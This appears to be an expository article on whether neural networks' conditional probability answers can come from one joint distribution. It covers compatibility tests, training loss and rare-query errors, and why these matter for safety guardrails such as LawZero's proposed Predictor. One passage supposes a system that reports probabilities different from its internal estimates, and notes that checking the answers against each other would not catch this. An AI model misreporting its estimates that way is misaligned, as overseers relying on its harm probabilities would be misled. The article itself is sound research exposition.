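# Coherence of neural networks' conditional probability answers with a single joint distribution

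## Conditional queries, joint distributions and networks that answer directly

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is the case, such as the chance that a train runs late given that it is raining. Statisticians have traditionally computed these probabilities from a joint distribution, which is a model of how all the quantities involved vary together. A neural network can skip that model. After training on enough examples, it takes the question as input and returns a probability in one forward pass, meaning one run through the network's layers. This is fast, and it works for questions whose exact answers would take far too long to compute. But the network produces each answer separately, and nothing forces the answers to agree with each other as the laws of probability require. A set of answers is coherent if a single joint distribution could have produced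 all of them. Coherence matters most when a later step, such as a safety proof, combines many answers into one conclusion.

### Four numbers and three rules

Take two variables with two values each. R is 1 if it rains on a given morning and 0 if it stays dry. L is 1 if the train is late and 0 if it is on time. The joint distribution gives a probability to every combination, and the four probabilities sum to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

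| | Late (L=1) | On time (L=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (R=1) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Dry (R=0) | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The totals along the edges of the table are marginal probabilities, each describing one variable regardless of the other. It rains on 40% of mornings, and the train is late on 30%. To find a conditional probability, we keep only the part of the table that matches what is known and divide by its total. On rainy mornings the train is late with probability 0.18/0.40 = 0.45, written P(L=1 | R=1). On dry mornings it is late with probability 0.12/0.60 = 0.20.

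Three rules connect these quantities. The chain rule builds a joint probability out of a marginal and a conditional:

P(R=1, L=1) = P(R=1) × P(L=1 | R=1) = 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18.

Bayes' rule turns a conditional around, from the chance of a late train given rain to the chance of rain given a late train:

P(R=1 | L=1) = P(L=1 | R=1) × P(R=1) / P(L=1) = 0.45 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.60.

The law of total probability recovers a marginal by splitting into cases and weighting each case by its own probability:

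P(L=1) = 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.30.

Answers computed from the table obey these rules automatically, because they all come from the same four cells. With two variables, there are six probabilities to ask for that one of them is 1: the two marginals, and the probability of each variable given either value of the other. Three numbers fix the whole table, because the four cells must sum to 1. The answers for P(R=1), P(L=1 | R=1) and P(L=1 | R=0) therefore determine the other three.

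### From a stored table to a direct answer

To get P(R=1 | L=1) from the table, we add the cells that match the evidence (0.18 and 0.12) and divide the cell of interest by the sum. The same method works for any number of variables, but the table doubles in size with each binary variable added. Thirty variables need a little over a billion cells, and answering a query about only two of them still requires summing over half the table. Graphical models reduce storage by building the joint distribution out of small factors that each involve a few variables, but in most such models exact summing still takes too much computation. People therefore use approximations such as loopy belief propagation, in which neighbouring variables exchange numerical messages for a number of rounds. The procedure has to be run again for each new query.

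Amortization moves this computation into training, so each later query takes little compute. An amortized predictor is a network trained once to map any query in a large family directly to an answer, with no fresh inference for each query. Thirty binary variables, for example, allow about two quadrillion different queries about a single variable given values for some set of the others, so training covers only a tiny fraction of them and the network has to generalise to the rest.

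Training also needs a score for each answer. The usual one is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. Suppose the network returns 0.9 for a late train on a rainy morning. If the train is late, the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. If it's on time, the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.30, because the network gave that outcome a probability of only 0.1. If the train is late on 45% of rainy mornings, the average loss is 1.31 for an answer of 0.9 and 0.73 for an answer of 0.6. An answer of 0.45 gives the lowest possible average, 0.69. So the network minimises its average loss (also known as cross-entropy) by returning the true conditional probability, even though no example in the data is labelled with that probability.

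*Query Training* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lehrach and colleagues, 2020), from the company Vicarious AI and MIT, presented an early design that combined these pieces. It aimed to train one network to estimate the probability of any variable given any partial evidence. Training a separate network for each pattern of known and unknown variables was impractical because the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of variables. Each training step draws an example from the data and a random mask that splits the example's variables into inputs and outputs. The network receives only the inputs and returns a separate probability distribution for each output variable. Log loss compares these distributions with the true values, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights. The masks come from a query distribution, which sets how often each query occurs in training. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues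 recommended matching this distribution to the queries expected in use, and making it uniform by default.

Each layer of the network was a round of belief propagation, and all the layers shared one set of parameters. These parameters described the data less well than the ones a conventional fit would aim for, but they gave better answers because training had tuned them to offset belief propagation's approximation errors. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues pointed out that the answers may no longer be consistent as a result. Applying the chain rule in one order need not give the same product as applying it in the other, although the training loss tends to bring the two products close.

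In the train example, suppose a network gets three answers exactly right (0.40 for rain, 0.45 for a late train given rain and 0.30 for a late train) but returns 0.55 instead of 0.60 for rain given a late train. The probability of rain and a late train together is then 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 when calculated from the probability of rain, but 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 when calculated from the probability of a late train. The error is small and would add little to the log loss, but no single table of four joint probabilities yields all four answers.

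Networks that answer directly are now common, and they differ mainly in what their variables are. Masked language models such as Google's BERT learn to fill in blanked-out words from the words around them. TabPFN, which is trained on many synthetic tables, takes a labelled table and a new row and returns probabilities for the row's missing label. Neural posterior estimators, used by scientists who work with simulators, take an observation and return a distribution over the simulator settings that could have produced it.

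### Probabilities inside a safety guarantee

A discrepancy between 0.18 and 0.165 is harmless for many uses, but it could be a problem for safety researchers who want to base proofs on such numbers.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety. They argued that testing alone can't supply one, since testers may miss the serious failures. Their scheme has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world outside it, and gives the probabilities of what follows from an action. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable; it might require that no action be likely to injure a person. The verifier produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the system satisfies the specification according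 to the world model. For a driverless car, the world model would cover the other road users, the weather and the car's own machinery, and the specification would be a rulebook for lawful and safe driving.

The strongest form of the certificate is a proof that a violation never happens. The certificate may also be a harm bound, which is a proved upper limit on the probability of a specified harm. A weaker form is an estimate of such a limit that converges as computation increases. Dalrymple and colleagues graded verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Sound bounds on the probability of failure begin at level 9.

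All of these guarantees are relative to the world model, so errors in the model weaken them. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, we can be at least (1−ε)^n confident that a policy proved safe in the model is safe in the real world. For an error rate of 0.1% per step over 100 steps, this bound is about 90%.

Engineers can write such a model by hand for an aircraft controller. Human users or the world economy are probably too complicated for that, so a model of them would have to be learned from data, and learned models are prone to being confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. The remedy in theory is Bayesian. One starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible theories before seeing the data, and conditions it on the data to get the posterior. (In the table, 0.40 is the prior probability of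 rain, and 0.60 is the posterior after one late train.) Several theories can then remain under consideration, each weighted by its posterior probability. Computing the posterior exactly is usually infeasible, and one of the routes that Dalrymple and colleagues suggested is to train a large neural network to estimate it, with the error expected to shrink as the network's size or training time grows. A proof that uses the model would then depend on an amortized predictor.

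### The Scientist AI Predictor

The most developed proposal of this kind comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) described LawZero's planned system, also called the Scientist AI, which combines an estimator of arbitrary probabilities with a generator that proposes hypotheses. They wanted the estimator to have no preferences about how the world turns out. One intended use is as a guardrail for other AI systems, for example by estimating whether running a piece of code would pose a security risk.

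In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formally defined the estimator, which they call the Predictor. Its variables are statements in natural language, mathematics or code that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it can't be a variable, but the statement that a particular person said hello can. The training data distinguish what someone claimed from what someone measured or proved, so a flat-earth website is recorded as a true statement that the site claimed the Earth is flat. The claim itself remains an open hypothesis, to which the Predictor can give a very low probability.

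A query is a pair (x, y), where x is the context and y is the statement whose probability is being estimated. The Predictor returns a number Q(y|x) between 0 and 1 that estimates the posterior probability P_n(y|x). Here P_n is the prior conditioned on a fixed dataset of n observations. The training objective is meant to reach its minimum only when Q matches P_n on every query. Q keeps no memory between queries. The Predictor can return its estimate directly or average over intermediate statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes.

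The guardrail would use these numbers to decide whether to release an answer. The surrounding software obtains two probabilities of a specified harm from the Predictor, one assuming the answer is released and one assuming it is withheld. It compares them in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. A rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70. Because the decision depends on the difference between two conditional answers, a small error in either can change the decision.

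Bengio and colleagues present a formal argument and do not report on a trained system. They prove some steps from stated requirements and support others with informal reasoning. The conversion of raw text into attributed statements appears only as a set of requirements, without a finished algorithm, and the empirical tests are future work. In announcing the work, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise described a formal case resting on assumptions, with experiments proposed to test them. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to the magazine article Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

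Bengio and colleagues compare a forward pass to intuitive thinking, calling it "fast and intuitive, but potentially incoherent", and expect that in practice Q will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution. The posterior P_n is a single joint distribution, so its conditional probabilities are consistent with one another. They argue for Q's accuracy on the grounds that it comes closer to P_n as training continues, which would also reduce the contradictions. But that claim is about the limit, and a deployed Predictor will have had a finite amount of training. Until Q reaches P_n, the probability of harm that the guardrail gets by asking directly may differ from the one that follows, by the law of total probability, from Q's answers about separate cases.

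## When a set of answers fits one joint distribution

A network's answers to a finite list of conditional queries are coherent if at least one joint distribution gives exactly those probabilities when we compute the same conditionals from it. Statisticians call such conditionals compatible. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions*, wrote this down for predictors whose workings are hidden. (An equivalent definition, due to Bruno de Finetti, is that nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against the stated probabilities.)

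Coherence is a property of a set of answers as a whole. A single answer about one variable given others is always coherent, because some joint distribution has that conditional. Adding answers to a set can create a contradiction but cannot remove one.

### The test for two binary variables

Suppose a network gives these four answers about X and Y, which each take the value 0 or 1:

P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.8 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.4

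P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.6 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.3

All four answers are valid probabilities, and each variable is more likely to be 1 when the other is. To test them, we convert probabilities to odds, p/(1−p). Given Y=1, the odds of X=1 are 0.8/0.2 = 4. Given Y=0, they are 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Going from Y=0 to Y=1 therefore multiplies the odds of X=1 by 6, and this factor is the odds ratio. The odds of Y=1 are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 given X=1 and 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 given X=0, so the odds ratio in that direction is 3.5.

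In a joint distribution, the two odds ratios must be equal. Write p11 for the probability that X=1 and Y=1, p10 for the probability that X=1 and Y=0, and so on. The odds of X=1 are p11/p01 given Y=1 and p10/p00 given Y=0, so their ratio is (p11 × p00)/(p10 × p01). The odds of Y=1 are p11/p10 given X=1 and p01/p00 given X=0, and their ratio is the same. No joint distribution can have an odds ratio of both 6 and 3.5, so the four answers are incoherent.

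If we change the 0.3 to 0.2, the odds of Y=1 given X=0 fall to 0.25, and 1.5/0.25 = 6. Now there is a joint distribution that reproduces all four answers:

| | Y=1 | Y=0 |
|---|---|---|
| X=1 | 12/35 | 8/35 |
| X=0 | 3/35 | 12/35 |

For example, P(Y=1 | X=0) is 3/(3+12) = 0.2. But we could also have kept the 0.3 and changed the 0.8 to 0.7, which makes both odds ratios 3.5. The test shows that the answers conflict, but not which of them is wrong.

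The conflict affects any data generated from the answers. Gibbs sampling, a standard method, draws X given the current Y, then Y given the new X, and repeats. Arnold, Castillo and Sarabia (2001) pointed out in *Conditionally Specified Distributions* that when the two conditionals are incompatible, the resulting joint distribution depends on which variable is drawn first in each round. With the original four answers, the long-run probability that both variables are 1 is about 0.35 if each round starts with X and about 0.38 if it starts with Y.

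### More than two values

Barry Arnold and S. James Press published the general theorem in 1989, although Arnold and his later co-authors suspected that it was much older. In any joint distribution, P(x|y)/P(y|x) equals P(x)/P(y). So for two proposed tables of conditionals to fit one joint distribution, dividing the P(x|y) table by the P(y|x) table must give a function of x alone times a function of y alone. The tables must have their zeros in the same places. If X can take infinitely many values, the function of x must also have a finite total, or it can't be rescaled into a marginal distribution.

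When no probability is zero, we can check this four cells at a time. Pick any two values of X and any two values of Y. The condition is

P(x₁|y₁) P(y₁|x₂) P(x₂|y₂) P(y₂|x₁) = P(y₁|x₁) P(x₁|y₂) P(y₂|x₂) P(x₂|y₁).

With the original four answers, the left side is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0576 and the right side is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.0336. With 0.2 in place of 0.3, both sides are 0.0384.

Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, gives a short proof that two positive tables are compatible exactly when every such condition holds. Suppose first that a joint distribution exists, and multiply both sides of the condition by P(x₁) P(x₂) P(y₁) P(y₂). Each conditional times the marginal of the value it conditions on is a joint probability, so both sides become the product of the same four joint probabilities. The marginals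 are positive, so dividing by them gives the condition.

For the converse, suppose that every four-point condition holds. We have to produce a joint distribution. Fix one value of each variable as a reference, x₀ and y₀, and define

P(x, y) = α × [P(x|y) / P(x₀|y)] × [P(y|x₀) / P(y₀|x₀)],

where α is the number that makes everything sum to 1. The formula walks from the reference cell to (x, y) in two steps. The right-hand bracket is the ratio between the cells (x₀, y) and (x₀, y₀), and the left-hand bracket is the ratio between (x, y) and (x₀, y).

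For fixed y, only the factor P(x|y) depends on x, so this joint distribution has the right conditionals for X given Y. The four-point condition for x, x₀, y and y₀ lets us rewrite the formula with the roles of X and Y exchanged, as a walk that changes y last. In that version, only the factor P(y|x) depends on y, so the conditionals for Y given X are also right.

The proof uses only the conditions that involve the reference values. Two variables with m and n values therefore need (m−1)(n−1) tests, or one test if both are binary. The joint distribution is also unique, because the answers fix the ratio between every pair of cells.

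### What zeros change

Zero probabilities are common when the variables are statements, as in LawZero's proposed Predictor, because contradictory statements can't both be true. If any of the four cells is zero in both tables, both sides of the four-point condition are zero, so the test passes automatically, whatever the other cells contain.

Emerson discusses an example from Arnold and Gokhale in which this happens everywhere. X and Y each have three values. The first number in each cell is P(y|x), and the second is P(x|y).

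| | y=1 | y=2 | y=3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x=1 | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2, 2/3 | 0, 0 |
| x=2 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2, 2/3 |
| x=3 | 1/2, 2/3 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/3 |

Any two rows and two columns contain at least one zero cell, so all nine four-point tests read 0 = 0. Yet no joint distribution fits. To see this, suppose the top left cell has joint probability t, and walk around the six nonzero cells:

- In row 1 the two values of y are equally likely, so the cell (1,2) also has probability t.
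- In column 2, x=2 is half as likely as x=1, so (2,2) has t/2.
- Row 2 gives (2,3) the same t/2, and column 3 halves it again, so (3,3) has t/4.
- Row 3 gives (3,1) the same t/4, and column 1 brings us back to (1,1) with t/8.

The only number equal to an eighth of itself is 0. Then all six cells are 0, and they can't sum to 1.

If all nine cells were positive, we could split this loop into smaller loops of four cells, and one of the four-point tests would have failed. The zeros remove the cells we would need for the split. *The Space of Compatible Full Conditionals is a Unimodular Toric Variety* (Slavkovic and Sullivant) proves the rule that covers every pattern of zeros. The tables must have their zeros in the same places, and the ratios around every loop must multiply to 1.

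Their result also covers more than two variables. With three binary variables, the eight cells of the joint distribution are the corners of a cube. A full conditional, which gives the distribution of one variable given the values of all the others, fixes the ratio between the probabilities at two neighbouring corners. The cube has twelve edges, so there are twelve answers. A joint distribution over eight cells has only seven free numbers, so the twelve answers must satisfy five independent conditions. If all the answers are positive, checking the loops around the six faces is enough. Slavkovic and Sullivant list 28 loops, and with some patterns of zeros the longer ones need checking too.

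A definition of compatibility must also cover conditions that have probability 0 under the joint distribution. The joint distribution has no conditional probabilities given such a condition, so there is nothing to compare the network's answers with. Emerson distinguishes weak from strong compatibility. Conditionals are weakly compatible if some joint distribution matches them wherever its own conditionals are defined. They are strongly compatible if, in addition, the tables contain no positive answers for conditions that have probability 0 under that distribution.

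Under the weak definition, a joint distribution can avoid a contradiction by giving the conditions involved probability 0. In an example from Emerson, X and Y run from 1 to 5. The answers about the values 1 and 2 have an odds ratio of 1 in one direction and 4 in the other, so they conflict. The answers about 4 and 5 are all 1/2 and fit together. A joint distribution that gives probability 1/4 to each combination of 4 and 5, and 0 to everything else, makes the whole set weakly compatible. But no joint distribution reproduces all the answers, including those given X=1, so the set isn't coherent. The difference matters for safety, where people often ask about conditions they hope will never occur. The weak definition would allow the answers about those conditions to contradict each other.

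Finally, more than one joint distribution can fit the answers when some of them are zero. Suppose the answers imply that X and Y are always equal. Then P(X=1) could be 0.1 or 0.9, because the conditionals don't determine how probability divides between the two values. The answers are still coherent, because coherence requires only that at least one joint distribution fit them. *Compatibility of Finite Discrete Conditional Distributions* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2010) studies such cases by reordering the rows and columns of the ratio table until it separates into blocks.

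### Any set of queries

The loop tests need complete tables of full conditionals. But an amortized predictor also answers queries with partial or no evidence, and a verifier may collect only some of its answers. For such a mixed set, we can treat the joint probabilities as unknowns and check whether the linear constraints given by the answers have a solution.

Suppose the network answers that the probability of A given B is q. This means P(A and B) = q × P(B). P(A and B) and P(B) are both sums of cells, and q is a known number, so the equation is linear in the cells. We write one equation for each answer, require every cell to be at least 0, and require all the cells to sum to 1. If the answers are coherent, the system has a solution. Arnold and colleagues set up the problem this way for two tables of conditionals, and Slavkovic and Sullivant note that the method works for any mixture of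 conditionals and marginals.

The equation for an answer also holds when P(B) is 0, since both sides are then 0. A solution therefore guarantees only weak compatibility unless we also require each condition to have positive probability. A linear program can check whether such a solution exists by making the smallest P(B) as large as possible. If that maximum is above 0, the answers are coherent.

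The network's four answers in the train example fail this test, because two require the cell for rain and a late train to be 0.18 and the other two require 0.165. *CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) gives a more extreme case, using a toy language in which every sentence has two words and every word is yes or no. A second yes has probability 0.9, and so does a first yes given a second yes, so the sentence "yes yes" has probability 0.81. But a first yes has probability 0.1, and so does a second yes given a first yes, which gives the same sentence probability 0.01.

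Answers that fit a joint distribution in every small group may still fit no single joint distribution overall. Suppose we ask a network about three binary variables, two at a time. For every pair, the network gives one variable a 0.2 chance of being 1 if the other is 1, and a 0.8 chance if the other is 0. Each pair fits a joint distribution in which the two variables differ with probability 0.8. But however we assign values to all three variables, at most two of the three pairs differ. In a full joint distribution, the three probabilities of differing can therefore add up to at most 2, while the network's answers require 2.4. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests language models on pairs of propositions, also cautions that passing every pairwise test does not establish that one joint distribution could generate all the answers.

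For small problems any standard linear programming software can settle the question, but with many variables there are far too many cells to list.

### Accuracy, calibration, honesty and noise

A network that answers 0.5 to every query about a binary variable is coherent and useless. Its answers all follow from the joint distribution in which each variable is an independent fair coin. On dry mornings, when the train is late 20% of the time, its average log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the right answer. (Even this network becomes incoherent if the variables have logical connections. If exactly one of three things must happen, three answers of 0.5 add up to 1.5.)

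Answers that fit one joint distribution are coherent, but they can still be very far from the true probabilities. If every answer were the true conditional probability, the set would be coherent, because the true probabilities all come from one joint distribution. An incoherent set therefore contains at least one wrong answer, though its errors may be tiny.

A classifier can also score well on common measures of accuracy while giving incoherent probabilities. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports that a system called Jev chose the right label for 91.0% of the requests in CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. But the probabilities Jev gave to the broader categories changed depending on how the question was asked, by an average of 0.349 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure of accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, so the probabilities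 can change a lot without affecting it.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that update as data arrive. By the law of total probability, such a model's current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it would make after the next observation, weighted by the probability it assigns to each observation. A model can predict accurately at every input and still fail this test. Replacing the current prediction with the average removes the contradiction, but Reason and colleagues stress that this may not bring the prediction closer to the truth.

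A network is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose the air pressure is high on half of all mornings and low on the rest, and it rains on 20% of high-pressure mornings and 60% of low-pressure ones. When asked whether it will rain, a network always answers 0.4, whatever the pressure. When asked whether it will stay dry, it answers 0.8 if the pressure is high and 0.4 if it's low. The network is perfectly calibrated, because events it gives 0.4 happen 40% of the time and events it gives 0.8 happen 80% of the time. But on a high-pressure morning, its probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.2.

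Wagner and colleagues argue that if two ways of computing the same probability disagree, at least one of them must be miscalibrated. That's true only if we judge calibration separately in each context. The usual measures pool many contexts, and the weather network would count as calibrated under them.

Reported answers are honest if they match the system's internal estimates. Suppose a system internally estimates a 5% chance that a piece of code will do damage, but computes all of its reported answers from a different joint distribution, in which the chance is 0.1%. Its answers are coherent, so comparing them with each other will not reveal the discrepancy. Conversely, a network may report all its estimates faithfully and still be incoherent because the estimates conflict. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat coherence as a property of a model's responses,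 which may or may not correspond to anything it believes.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different numbers, and those numbers could clash even if the typical answers were coherent. To test whether incoherence might just be this noise, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for probabilities about the next day's stock returns, putting every question to it five times in separate sessions. In 95% of cases all five answers were identical. Averaging the five made the forecasts only modestly more coherent, so most of the incoherence came from stable answers that didn't fit together. A predictor that returns its probability in a single deterministic forward pass has no such randomness to average away.

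## Why training query by query leaves contradictions

When a network gives stable answers that contradict each other, the contradictions come from what it learned. Log loss scores each answer against the observed outcome without comparing it to the other answers. If training reached the lowest possible loss, the answers would still be coherent, because they would all match the true probabilities. In practice, training stops short of that, and the remaining errors can make the answers inconsistent.

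### What log loss measures

Write P(y|x) for the true probability of outcome y given evidence x, and Q(y|x) for the network's answer. The average log loss on this query is

−Σ P(y|x) ln Q(y|x),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. It splits into two parts:

−Σ P(y|x) ln P(y|x) + Σ P(y|x) ln [P(y|x) / Q(y|x)].

The first term is the entropy of the true conditional, which is the loss of a perfect answer. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true conditional and the network's answer, which is zero if the answer is exactly right and positive otherwise. In the train example, answering 0.9 instead of 0.45 on rainy mornings gives a divergence of about 0.63.

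Training averages this loss over many queries. A query's weight is the share of training examples in which it occurs. That depends on how often training asks about those variables given that kind of evidence, and on how often the evidence takes those particular values in the data. The excess loss E, meaning the loss above the lowest possible value, is therefore

E = Σ w(q) × D(q),

where w(q) is the weight of query q and D(q) is the divergence on it. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, write the excess loss in this form for models that learn by filling in hidden variables.

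None of the terms can be negative, so if E is zero, D(q) is zero for every query with positive weight, and the network returns the true conditional on all of them. These answers are coherent because the true conditionals come from one joint distribution. Queries with zero weight don't appear in the sum, so even a perfect minimiser could answer them in any way. Wu and colleagues attach the same caveat to fitting a joint distribution to a network's answers, where a perfect fit shows compatibility only on the queries that had positive weight.

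Away from the minimum, a contradiction can add very little to the loss. Suppose the training examples are divided equally among four kinds of question about the train: whether it will rain, whether the train will be late, whether it will be late given the weather, and whether it rained given how the train ran. The network gets everything right except that it returns 0.55 instead of 0.60 for rain given a late train. A quarter of the examples are of the fourth kind, and the train is late in 30% of those, so this query makes up 7.5% of the training examples. The divergence on it is 0.005, so the mistake adds only 0.0004 to the average loss, which would otherwise be 0.6243.

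### More answers than free numbers

A joint distribution over d binary variables has 2^d − 1 free parameters, because its 2^d probabilities must sum to 1. It has d × 2^(d−1) full conditionals, because any of the d variables can be the one in question and the others can take 2^(d−1) combinations of values. If the evidence can be partial, each of the other variables can be 0, 1 or unknown, so there are d × 3^(d−1) queries about a single variable.

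| Binary variables | Free numbers in the joint distribution | Full conditionals | Single-variable queries with any evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,120 | 196,830 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 16.1 billion | 2.06 quadrillion |

*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) uses this kind of count to explain why models like BERT can contradict themselves. The joint distribution over texts of L tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L − 1 free probabilities. A masked model that predicts one blanked-out token can be asked about any of L positions, with V^(L−1) possible surroundings for each, and every answer contains V − 1 free probabilities. That makes L × V^(L−1) × (V − 1) free probabilities, which is almost L times as many as in the joint distribution when the vocabulary is large. Queries with several blanks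 add more.

Each surplus number adds a condition that coherent answers must satisfy, so three binary variables give five conditions and ten give 4,097. With three variables, the coherent sets of answers form a seven-dimensional surface inside a twelve-dimensional space. Adding a small independent error to each of the twelve answers in a coherent set almost certainly moves the set off this surface.

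The count shows that contradictions are possible but doesn't prove that they occur. Wagner and colleagues give a counterexample, a masked model that gets its probabilities by counting how often each short run of words appears in a corpus. It answers as many queries as a neural network would, but its conditionals are coherent because they are all ratios of entries in a single table of counts. A neural network has no such table. The count also assumes that all the answers can vary independently, which a neural network's can't, because it has far fewer weights than there are queries. Young and colleagues therefore call the surplus a prerequisite for inconsistencies and leave open how training produces them.

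### Rare queries

Since no term in the excess loss is negative, each one can be at most E. The divergence on a query of weight w is therefore at most E/w. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, turns this into a limit on the error in the probabilities themselves:

total variation error ≤ √(E/2w).

For a yes-or-no question, the total variation error is the difference between the network's probability and the true one. If the excess loss is 0.01, a query with weight 0.1 can be off by at most about 0.22. For a query with weight 0.0001, the formula gives a limit of about 7, which rules out no error because a probability can't be off by more than 1. The same is true at any weight of 0.005 or less.

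Safety-critical queries are often this rare, because they concern accidents, attacks or actions that nobody has yet taken. Suppose one kind of emergency makes up one in 10,000 training queries. The true probability of harm in it is 0.5, but the network answers 0.01. The divergence is 1.61, which adds only 0.00016 to the average loss. That is less than half of what the network in the train example added by answering 0.55 instead of 0.60. If the network's answers to more frequent queries imply the correct 0.5 through Bayes' rule, its direct answer contradicts them by 0.49.

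More training doesn't necessarily fix such an error. Cai and Shi consider data that fall into two distinct groups, such as code and prose. Suppose a model predicts perfectly within each group but assigns the wrong overall probability to each one. This error noticeably affects its predictions only when little or none of a text is revealed, because a longer excerpt makes the group obvious. If every training query reveals a lot of the text, the excess loss from the error shrinks exponentially as the amount revealed grows, and so does the training signal that would correct it.

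In one experiment, Cai and Shi used 63 variables and a model that started with an estimate of 40% for one group's share, when the true share was 50%. They trained only this estimate and kept everything else correct. When training queries revealed 31 variables, their formula predicted that halving the error would take about 1.1 billion steps, and no run halved it within 100,000. When they changed 10% of the queries to reveal a single variable, halving the error took 776 steps with exact gradients and a median of 900 with sampled ones. So the choice of query distribution can determine whether an error disappears in practice.

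Cai and Shi assume that each model's answers come from one joint distribution, so their models are wrong but coherent. An ordinary amortized predictor has no such constraint. It could answer correctly when given a lot of evidence and wrongly when given little, and the two sets of answers would then conflict.

They also prove that including a fixed share of queries with no evidence is enough to control the error in the whole joint distribution. This result requires a loss that scores all the variables together. Query Training and BERT-style models score each output variable separately, so a query with no evidence tests only each variable's marginal distribution.

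### Different errors on different queries

Contradictions can appear on common queries too. Suppose a network is too small to take the weather into account when predicting the train, though it can take the train into account when predicting the weather. Training settles on the best constant probability that the train is late, 0.30, for rainy and dry mornings alike. For rain, the network correctly answers 0.60 if the train was late and 0.31 if it was on time. The network has reached the lowest loss its size allows, but its answers about the train imply that the train and the weather are independent, which contradicts its answers about rain.

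Approximate inference has a similar effect, even with a perfect model of the data. Loopy belief propagation, which Query Training builds into its network, gives exact answers when the links between the unknown variables form no loops. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues point out that evidence can break loops, so the same procedure may be exact for one query and wrong for another.

Three binary variables A, B and C are enough to show this. Each variable equal to 1 multiplies a combination's weight by 1.5, and each pair of equal variables multiplies it by 3. The combination 1, 1, 1 thus has weight 1.5³ × 3³ ≈ 91.1, and 0, 0, 0 has weight 3³ = 27. Dividing all eight weights by their total gives the joint distribution.

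- With no evidence, the true probability that A is 1 is 0.719. The links form a triangle, so messages travel round it and the procedure counts the same information more than once. It returns 0.761.
- With B known, only the link between A and C is left, and the procedure is exact. It returns 0.897 for A=1 given B=1, and 0.263 given B=0.

B is in the same position as A, so the procedure also returns 0.761 for B=1. By the law of total probability, the chance that A is 1 should be 0.897 × 0.761 + 0.263 × 0.239 = 0.746, but the direct answer is 0.761. Any change to the factors that corrected the direct answer would make some of the exact answers wrong. Query training can only reduce some of these errors by increasing others, with the balance set by the weights of the queries.

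Reason and colleagues note the same gap between target and result in predictors that map a whole dataset directly to a prediction, such as TabPFN. The exact Bayesian posterior that these predictors approximate is coherent, but their approximation is not. We cannot tell how incoherent a predictor will be just from knowing that its target is Bayesian.

If contradictions are leftover error, removing them should sometimes improve predictions. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) offers some support for this. It builds a joint distribution over two tokens that nearly matches a masked model's answers. The conditionals of that joint distribution occasionally predicted text better than the model's own answers.

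### One fixed order

GPT-style language models avoid this problem for one family of queries, those that ask for the probability of each token given the ones before it. With three binary variables, such a model gives one number for the first variable, two for the second (one for each value of the first) and four for the third. That makes seven, the number of free parameters in the joint distribution. Whatever the seven answers are, multiplying them along the chain gives eight probabilities that sum to 1. Young and colleagues conclude that a next-token model can't contradict itself in this way, even before training. For this reason, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2 as a control in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*. Its conflict score is exactly zero, while all five masked models they tested had nonzero scores.

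The guarantee covers the probability of the next token given the preceding text, and everything that follows from those probabilities. The joint distribution also implies answers to queries in other orders, such as the probability of the first word given the last. But computing that probability requires summing over every text that could come between the two words, which is infeasible when the texts are long.

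Training a second model in the other direction doesn't remove the contradictions. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that a true joint distribution gives a text the same probability in whatever order we multiply the conditionals. They then trained 27 GPT-2 models of three sizes on neuroscience papers, with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. Each model was coherent on its own. But the forward models predicted the text slightly better than the backward ones and much better than the scrambled ones, so the models had learned different joint distributions from the same data.

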